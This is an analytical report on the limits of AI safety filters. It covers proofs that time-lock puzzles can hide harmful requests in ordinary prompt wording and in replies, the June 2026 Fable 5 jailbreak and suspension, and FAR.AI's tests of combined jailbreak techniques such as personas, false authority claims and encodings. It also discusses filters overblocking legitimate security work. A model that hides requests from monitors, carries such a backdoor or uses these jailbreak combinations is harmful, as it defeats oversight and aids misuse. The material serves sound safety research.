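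Glukhov and colleagues describe one design that could give firm guarantees. The provider approves a fixed list of prompt and reply templates, such as a reminder request with blanks for the contact and the subject. To rule out mosaics as well, the provider would have to check every combination of entries, which could take far too much computation. An email assistant could work with such a list, but a general chat assistant would lose most of its value.

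The researchers therefore want providers to treat misuse as a security problem. Providers would decide which users and tools to trust, limit what the others can do, and monitor them. *Position* (2024), a revised version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues for new approaches.

### Time-lock puzzles

A secret code works against a filter because the user has information that the filter lacks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which the filter has all the information it needs but too little time to use it. The construction uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Anyone can solve such a puzzle, but only after a long computation that its creator can skip.

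Take the number 77. The puzzle is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 at each step:

```
2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16
```

Squaring a number ten times raises it to the power 2^10, or 1,024, so the answer is the remainder of 2^1024, which is 16.

The puzzle's creator chose 77 by multiplying 7 by 11, and can use these factors to take a shortcut. Subtracting 1 from each factor and multiplying the results gives 6 × 10 = 60. The 60th power of any number that shares no factor with 77 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77, so only the exponent's remainder after division by 60 matters. Since 1,024 = 17 × 60 + 4, the creator only needs to calculate 2^4 = 16.

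The general puzzle uses a number n that is the product of two large primes, p and q, a starting number r and a number of squarings t:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

shortcut: replace 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1)

In the small example, anyone can factor 77, and the remainders start repeating after five squarings. With a number hundreds of digits long, factoring is impractical and repetitions are too rare to help. A puzzle with a billion squarings would take its creator only a few thousand multiplications. Extra processors barely help anyone else, because each squaring needs the result of the previous one.

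Nobody has proved that solving the puzzle without the factors must take this long. Cryptographers believe it because decades of work have produced no general shortcut. A large quantum computer could find the factors, but researchers have designed other time-lock puzzles that may resist quantum computers.

### A request hidden in ordinary wording

The puzzle's solution can serve as a key. With the toy solution of 16, a sender could move each letter sixteen places along the alphabet, which turns "tea" into "juq". The sender would publish "juq" with the puzzle. Anyone who did the ten squarings could find the key and recover "tea".

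A filter could block any prompt that contained "juq" and a row of strange numbers, so Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle and the locked message in the wording of an ordinary prompt. A person asking for a poem might write "Hi" or "Hello", and "short" or "brief". If the person would otherwise choose at random, each choice can carry one bit of a hidden message. Ten such choices give 1,024 natural prompts.

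In practice, the possible words are rarely equally likely. Suppose a writer uses "brief" a quarter of the time and "short" otherwise. A program could draw two random bits and write "brief" only for 00. A reader who saw "short" would know only that the bits were 01, 10 or 11. The researchers' sampling method carries this remaining uncertainty over to the next choice, so a reader with the same method can eventually recover every bit.

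The theorem requires innocent prompts to have high entropy, meaning they vary unpredictably enough to hold the puzzle. If innocent users could send only ten different prompts, a filter could permit those ten and block everything else. The approved list that Glukhov and colleagues describe works the same way.

The puzzle must also look random. Ball and colleagues process it so that no sufficiently fast filter can reliably distinguish it from random bits. Such a filter also can't tell the resulting prompt from an innocent one, because both appear to come from random choices of wording.

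The last part of the proof is a model built to recover the bits from the wording of each prompt, solve the puzzle and try to unlock a message. If this reveals a harmful request, the model answers it. Otherwise, it answers the visible prompt as usual, so it behaves normally for nearly all innocent users.

The informal theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Under that assumption, for any high-entropy source of innocent prompts, there is a source of harmful prompts and a model that obeys them, such that no filter can tell the two sources apart if it runs significantly faster than the model.

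"Significantly faster" here means that if the model can take t steps, the filter is limited to fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. The researchers don't calculate ε. If it were 0.5 and the model could take a million steps, the proof would cover filters limited to roughly a thousand.

These steps must run in sequence, so the proof depends less on the number of parameters than on how long each system can compute. A guard model that returns a one-word verdict runs far fewer sequential steps than an assistant that reasons for thousands of tokens.

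Ball and colleagues also prove versions for slower filters. In the table, "any feasible filter" means a filter whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

| Filter the proof covers | What the attacker needs from the model | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter much faster than the model | No key | Time-lock puzzles exist |
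| Any feasible input filter | A shared secret key | One-way functions exist |
| Any feasible input filter | The model's public key | Public-key encryption exists |
| Any feasible output filter, even one slower than the model | No key | Time-lock puzzles exist |

### Replies whose harm appears later

In the proof about input filters, the model answers the hidden request in plain language, which an ordinary output filter might catch. The researchers therefore needed another proof for output filters.

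In this proof, the output filter can run for longer than the model and read both the prompt and the reply. The model hides a locked message in the wording of a harmless-looking reply. Someone who spends enough time can unlock the message later, but the filter has to decide before then.

The proof assumes that nobody can easily tell from the reply whether it is harmful. The researchers accept that filtering is simple when people can tell, as with a plain recipe for a poison. They are more concerned about advanced systems whose advice has consequences that are hard to foresee. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients.

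The proof constructs both a model and a measure of harm, rather than analysing business plans. The measure counts a reply as harmful because of the message locked inside it. The proof shows that output filtering can be impossible for some kinds of harm, but it doesn't identify any real ones. The result would matter most where a user could run days of computation on a reply that the filter has to judge in a second.

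### From the proofs to deployed models

The proofs establish that undetectable prompts exist for some model. The input-filter theorem doesn't show that any particular deployed model is open to attack by such prompts, because the proof builds a new model around an existing one, according to *Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

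The model in the proof resembles one with a backdoor. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes backdoors that a company could build into a model and open with a secret key. In the time-lock version, the attacker doesn't need a secret key, but someone must still have given the model its unusual behaviour.

Ball and colleagues offer two reasons to take the result seriously anyway. An outside regulator may not know how a model works, so its filter ought to be safe for any model, including a malicious one. Weaknesses that look artificial have also led to real losses. People had regarded a flaw in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain as a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

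Ordinary models can also decode many messages without a special mode if a user tells them to, but the user has to put that instruction in the prompt, where a filter may recognise it. The attack then lacks the entirely normal-looking prompt that makes the theorem so strong.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, adds experiments with two small guard models. Of 1,097 jailbreak prompts in plain text, 34% got past Llama Guard 2. When the researchers put the prompts into five simple codes, between 66% and 88% got past it. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79% of the prompts in plain text and between 78% and 92% in the codes.

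The researchers present these results as support for their theory, but the support is indirect because none of the five codes is a time-lock puzzle and a normaliser could undo most of them. The experiment confirms other studies' finding that small guards can't decode text. The paper gives only two examples for a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In October 2025, Fairoze and colleagues took the idea further by hiding harmful requests in simple puzzles, and they obtained forbidden answers from several commercial assistants. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) attributes this to filters too weak to solve the puzzles. Ball and colleagues instead describe it as a failure of the safeguards trained into the models. If they are right, we can learn little about separate filters from the attack. The attack also didn't need the mathematics of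 the proof. Fairoze told the magazine, "We didn't really use any actual cryptography."

The input-filter theorem with time-lock puzzles covers only filters much faster than the model, so the magazine overstates the results when it concludes that they should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. None of the proofs gives a failure rate for ordinary users or ordinary attackers. A filter could have a provable weakness that nobody ever finds, or it could fail every day for reasons unrelated to cryptography.

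Only tests can reveal those everyday failures. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) measured the delay and price of several filters on 417 examples of a gradual-escalation attack, and separately tested how often filters flagged harmless questions. One harmless question asked how the two Columbine school shooters had planned their attack. The filters mistook this historical question for a request for help, an error that theorems about puzzles would not predict.

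*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) reports that some harmful answers got past several kinds of filter on several models. It attributes this to the filters' limited time and computing power, which keep them from reliably detecting everything harmful that a model can write. The finding is consistent with the proof by Ball and colleagues, but poorly trained filters would also miss some harmful answers.

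### Ways around the proofs

An operator can reject one of the assumptions behind the proofs. The simplest to reject is that the filter must allow text it can't read. Blocking such text stops most encrypted messages, because they look like gibberish, but it also hinders people who send unusual files or program code. It doesn't stop the hidden requests of Ball and colleagues, which are readable. To block those, the operator would have to remove the variety from innocent prompts, which would mean accepting only prompts on an approved list.

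Rewording each prompt before the model receives it would do less damage, and would keep the attacker's exact wording from reaching the model. Ball and colleagues prove that a hidden request can survive such changes if a suitable watermark can survive them. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the wording that identifies a text's source. No known watermark survives every possible edit, so a thorough rewording might destroy the puzzle. It would also spoil prompts in which the wording matters, such as a request to proofread a letter.

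A filter as strong as the model would remove the speed difference that the input-filter proof depends on. Running such a filter on every exchange could roughly double computing costs. A cascade would normally reduce the cost by sending only suspicious exchanges to the strong filter, but the hidden requests look innocent, so the first stage would have no basis for sending them on.

Marinov and Fitzgerald raise two further objections to a filter as strong as the model. First, developers would have to make the filter itself safe, which is as hard as making the model safe, and if they succeeded, they could use the filter in place of the model. Second, although the theorem doesn't rule out such a filter, attackers might find prompts that fool it in other ways.

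A similar disagreement concerns a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to build AI systems that explain the world without pursuing goals, and to use them as guardrails for systems that act. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system at all. One possible answer is that the guardrail can judge actions but is designed not to carry them out, so it can't replace a system that people want to act for them.

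The proofs assume that the filter works only from text, which isn't true of a filter that reads the model's internal states. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external guards miss important information because they can't observe what happens inside the model. In the input-filter proof, the model has to solve a puzzle to recover the harmful request before it can answer, so an activation probe might detect the request at that point without solving the puzzle itself. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a model from another company usually lacks. Probes also make errors. Glukhov and colleagues left such methods out of their proofs but doubted that anyone could guarantee their reliability.

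An operator could also rely on elaborate encodings being hard to use. The proofs assume that the model can follow any rule and that the attacker can devise one, but most people can't construct a time-lock puzzle, and complicated disguises have often made models' answers worse. Relying on this difficulty takes no extra work at first, but the protection weakens as models make fewer mistakes and gain tools for running code. It also depends on attackers lacking skill, and one expert can write a program that many others use.

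### Judgment and intelligence

Ball and colleagues conclude from their proofs that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. They argue that developers can't build a powerful model without regard to safety and leave a separate filter to decide what is harmful, because the filter would need to be intelligent enough to understand everything the model understands. Wei and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2023 from their experiments.

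In the 2026 version, the researchers add that spending on safety "must match or exceed" spending on capability. The proofs don't support a rule that exact. They show that a filter can fail when it runs for far fewer steps than the model, but they don't settle the wide range of cases between that and equal resources. They also don't show that equal resources would be enough, and a company could spend heavily on a filter that attackers still learn to fool.

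The researchers also recommend that government auditors have access to a model's weights (its learned parameters). This recommendation follows more directly from the input-filter proof, in which the model behaves normally on nearly every innocent prompt. An auditor who could only send it ordinary questions and read the answers would almost certainly approve it.

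## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, when the US government placed it under export controls. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the filters meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. While the model was unavailable, people argued mostly about whether the answers the researchers had obtained were dangerous at all. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an improved filter.

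### Fallback to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic considers that model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so it released two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations find and repair flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. It released Fable 5 to the public with safety filters.

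In its launch post, Anthropic describes separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a competing model on Claude's replies). The company's earlier biology filters blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons. Fable 5's filters covered most biology and chemistry, because Anthropic was no longer sure that the narrow set was enough. The skills that help a model design a gene therapy could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

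When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answers in place of Fable 5, and the system notifies the user of the switch. After a false alarm, the user therefore still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, so the operator can set a lower threshold for flagging than if every flag ended in a refusal.

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, including those triggered by correct flags as well as wrong ones. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's weapons filters blocked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many queries and the new filters cover far more subjects.

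Falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 withholds only the abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. If Opus 4.8 can do a harmful task and its own safeguards don't stop it, the user still gets help. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) quote Danny Jenkins, the head of a security company, who said he had used a Claude model less powerful than Fable 5 to infect a machine with ransomware in a demonstration. Fallback therefore makes sense if the main danger comes from the newest model's extra abilities, but much less sense if older models are already dangerous enough.

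Before the launch, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said at the time that it probably couldn't prevent such jailbreaks completely and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive to find.

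### What the cyber filter blocks, monitors and allows

In July, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should do. It divides requests into four categories, two of which are "dual use", meaning the same help can serve defence or attack. One example is penetration testing, in which someone tries to break into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
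|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
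| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing malware, security training | Allow |

Fraud, cheating in games and automated ticket buying are outside these classifiers' scope.

Anthropic knowingly blocks many requests in the third category and some in the fourth. It calls these probably harmless requests a safety margin, and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is in practice a low threshold for blocking, but it also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a technique that only slightly misleads the classifier may obtain only the harmless answers inside the margin.

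The company also checks past traffic for patterns of misuse that are not visible in any single request. To do this, it began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, whose data it promised not to use for training.

The two dual-use categories are hard for any filter to distinguish. The boundary depends partly on whether other models could find the same flaw, but the flaws in the code may still be unknown when the request arrives. The classifier can make a prediction from the kind of code or wait for the reply. The boundary also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

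### From a phone call to export controls

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a member of Project Glasswing. According to Herrera and Nolan, its researchers found the bypass while testing Fable 5 in the week of its release, and they promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. At their suggestion, he raised it the same day with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and added that other companies' models worried him too.

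At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat.

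The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The two sides gave different accounts of that day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's side complained that it had received almost no information. Both accounts could be largely true. Anthropic told officials that the bypass did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and if it believed this, it would have seen little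 to fix.

Officials were also angry about how Anthropic had behaved. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if the company had paused access or moved to fix the bypass instead of dismissing it. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports complaints that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. The company was already in a legal dispute with the administration over military use of its models. The export controls are a poor measure of how dangerous the bypass was, because these grievances could have contributed to them.

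Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had shut it off.

### The new classifier

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few remaining answers may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. Flagged requests still go to Opus 4.8.

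There is no independent measurement of the 99% figure. Poireault (2026) repeats it in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* and attributes it to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's post, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but the post gives no results from those tests.

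Even if the figure is accurate, it covers one known technique, and the tests by Nasr and colleagues showed that such figures are a poor guide to how well a defence stops attacks adapted to it. The useful number would be how often the new classifier stops variations written by people who know it exists.

Anthropic says that the repaired classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how much more often, and no outside study has measured the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had already complained about the first version, which many found too strict.

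### The dispute over severity

According to Anthropic, the bypass led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The company then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could produce the same demonstration.

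The officials who spoke to Anthropic maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* describes a fear that these capabilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them". The order contained no technical details.

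The closest thing to an outside review came from Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and has designed programmes for reporting software flaws. Anthropic invited her to review Amazon's report and gave her a copy. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents and that the model had helped in exactly the way defenders need. She has not published tests of her own.

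Anthropic's comparison shows that the answers in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained. According to the company, the flaws were minor and already known, so weaker models might be expected to find them. Anthropic also says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in the report. They don't show whether Fable 5, under the same technique, would have found flaws that otherwise only Mythos 5 can find.

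The demonstration code is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that the bypass reached only into the safety margin. Finding simple flaws fits that description, but the company's own list puts exploit development in the high-risk category that the classifiers should block. Anthropic mentioned only the flaws in its statement of 12 June, and mentioned the code in its account of 30 June.

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) says that Amazon's concern centred on these demonstrations, or "proofs of concept", which security teams routinely write to understand and repair flaws. A demonstration that any small model can write hardly justifies emergency controls. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about the answers Amazon obtained, but the government's broader worry about the technique remains untested in public.

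### A draft scale for jailbreaks

Part of the difficulty was that companies and governments had no common way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale uses four criteria to assign a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

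| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

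The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Raters can raise this level but can't lower it. They can raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is possible soon. If capability gain scores zero, scoring stops and the rating is CJS-0.

Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a free logging component that a vast number of programs contain. In the example, a jailbreak leads a model to find this flaw in December 2021, before anyone else does. Capability gain is high because no existing tool can find the flaw. A technique that finds only this one flaw scores zero for breadth, but raters could still raise the level because so much software is exposed.

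Now suppose a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell today. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and works on the first attempt. The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4, at the other end of the scale, to a public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks.

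If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would also have a capability gain of zero and rate CJS-0. An official who believed the technique could reach Mythos's full abilities would score it much higher. Both sides could have used the scale in June to see which test to run, though it wouldn't have settled the argument.

However, because severity is measured against existing tools, the same jailbreak gets a lower score each time a rival company releases a more capable model without strong filters. An attack would still harm its victims just as much. A falling score therefore doesn't mean that the world has become safer, though the criterion makes sense for deciding how much one company's filter matters.

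### Plain text with an unknown purpose

Encoding a harmful request, putting it in an image or splitting it over several turns keeps a filter from reading it or piecing it together. But even when a request to look for flaws in a program is complete and in plain English, the filter may still be unable to tell whether it is harmful, because the program's maintainer and an attacker can send exactly the same words. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes this as the dilemma behind the shutdown.

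A stronger classifier wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the text doesn't contain the information it would need. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A user can state both in the prompt, but an attacker can make the same claims.

An operator can try to give help that is more useful to defenders than to attackers. In the earlier example of the surprise party, the assistant could withhold a colleague's route home and still help with the invitation. Anthropic tries something similar by allowing the repair of known flaws and blocking automatic exploit writing. This separation is incomplete, because an attacker can sometimes work out an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from its repair, and a defender who can't test an exploit may not know whether the repair works.

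If defenders outnumber attackers among the users, a filter that blocks ambiguous requests mostly turns away defenders, but a filter that allows those requests gives the few attackers the model's full ability.

### Complaints from defenders

Many security researchers thought Anthropic was already blocking too much before the government intervened. In an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, security leaders wrote that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that people in the field had joked about them on launch day (Fortune, 2026). They also disputed that Fable 5 gave attackers a unique advantage, because AI systems had been finding flaws and writing working exploits since the previous year.

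After the model came back, Moussouris renewed the criticism in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argues that defenders code and debug every day, so a filter that diverts this work to a weaker model slows down the people it should protect. Attackers can meanwhile use open or foreign models. She compares this with the 1990s, when US export controls on strong encryption led companies to ship weak ciphers that criminals later exploited.

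Moussouris's argument is strongest for flaws that many models can find, where blocking Fable 5 hinders defenders and barely affects anyone else. It is weaker for flaws that only the newest models can find, because an attacker can't simply switch to another model. She wants to remove only the guardrails most likely to obstruct defenders or greatly increase computing costs. She gives no measurements of how often guardrails obstruct defenders.

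### Verified access

An operator that can't tell a request's purpose from its text can check the person instead. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives vetted organisations weaker filters for authorised security work. According to SecurityWeek, in August 2026 it covered the company's Opus and Sonnet models, and access to Mythos-class models was to follow. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announces that the programme expanded on 6 October to three tiers, each of which includes Mythos 5.1. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), OpenAI was already vetting security researchers similarly when Fable 5 came out.

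Mike Britton of the security company Abnormal AI defended the approach in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, arguing that trusted institutions get real value from using a model to find and repair flaws, without creating new risks. His claim about risk is too optimistic, because an employee could misuse the access or a criminal could steal an account. Verification lowers the risk and gives investigators a name to start from, but monitoring is still necessary.

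Before the Fable 5 release, the US government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The company named in press reports denied any links to China.

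Moussouris objects that most defenders will never qualify. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have no security department to vouch for them, and the people who depend on that program are still exposed.

In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Mythos 5 was also available inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether the customer repairs them. Business customers can use Mythos 5's successor there without joining the verification programme. This route restricts what people can do with the model instead of who can use it. It should make an open-ended attack harder, although a customer might still scan someone else's code.

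### Fewer blocks in later versions

Anthropic later narrowed the filters twice. With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, it expected 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology.

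If both cyber reductions applied in full to the same user, about 16% of the original interventions would remain. All these figures come from Anthropic, and none is a false-positive rate.

A filter could block fewer requests because it misses more harmful ones. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. That claim would need the same kind of outside testing as the 99% figure.

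Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, while biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes a case from Fable 5.1 in which a user asked the model to connect to a cloud server. The filter diverted the request to Opus 4.8 as high-risk activity, although Fable itself had set up the cloud account.

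## Four deployed models tested with combined attacks, July 2026

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers mostly compare their safeguards with their own earlier ones. A buyer can't use those comparisons to work out which company's model is hardest to misuse. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models.

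In summer 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of 29 June and the other three models in the week of 13 July, after Fable 5 had returned with its improved filter.

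### Building attacks from parts

Jailbreaks often combine several techniques because a combination can succeed where each technique alone fails, as Wei and colleagues found in 2023. For the July 2026 tests, researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and sorted them into four families.

| Family | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the request, for example as a gap in a document |
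| Augmentation | 21 | Adds pressure, such as a persona or a false claim of authority |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form, for example to Base64, ROT13 or a picture of text |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed later message, such as a request for more detail |

Each attack has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and sometimes a follow-up. Each of the 21 augmentations can be present or absent, which gives about 2 million combinations, and the other components bring the total to over 100 million. The researchers allowed only one transformation because models often can't read text after two transformations.

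FAR.AI's software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, spread evenly over the core strategies. A single experienced tester specified the other 500, which the report calls "expert-guided". The tester also divided these evenly among the core strategies and left out techniques that rarely work, but didn't tailor the attacks to any model.

### Scoring the replies

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are for technical details that are harmful whatever the reason for asking, and in the other half the harmful purpose is obvious.

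Running 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would take 540,000 conversations per model, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If at least half succeeded, they tried 24 others, and if at least half of those succeeded, they ran all 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

A language model judged whether each reply complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful information listed in a marking scheme. Older studies often counted any reply that opened agreeably as a success. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that method no longer works because OpenAI trains its models to give a safe answer where they can. For example, a model might answer a question about making explosives with a list of licensed pyrotechnicians.

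People checked the judge on 600 replies. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% on average, barely above the threshold. In biology, the judge missed 33% of real successes, so the same jailbreak would average 67% and normally fall below the threshold.

A biological jailbreak could still pass, since ten attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did. But the counts are probably too low, especially in biology. The judge missed successful jailbreaks at similar rates for Gemini and Grok 4.3, so the comparison between Google and xAI is more reliable. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the human check covered 200 replies from earlier models and found no successful jailbreaks, so there is no estimate of how many the judge would miss.

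### Hundreds of jailbreaks for two models, none for the others

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Both kinds of attack did best in the same domains, which suggests that the tester exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more efficiently.

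If the random sample is representative, more than 6 million of the possible combinations would work on Grok. Most would be variations on a few ideas, but SpaceXAI could never block them one prompt at a time. It would have to make the model and its filters resist the individual techniques that the attacks combine.

The researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times in plain form, without a jailbreak. Grok gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none.

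The $58 and $278 figures are the cost of the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues also made more careful estimates for each domain, which include the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and adjust for near-duplicates. These range from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology, where the search found nothing.

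The launch post makes stronger claims about Grok than the technical report supports. The post says that a $58 attack obtained harmful information in every domain, but the report lists no universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The post also gives $24 for the cyber domain, but the more careful estimate is $206.

Almost anyone can afford even the higher prices. Someone Claude refuses can try Grok or Gemini instead, so one company's strong safeguards protect the public only to the extent that other models lack the same dangerous abilities or have good safeguards too.

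### What a search that finds nothing can establish

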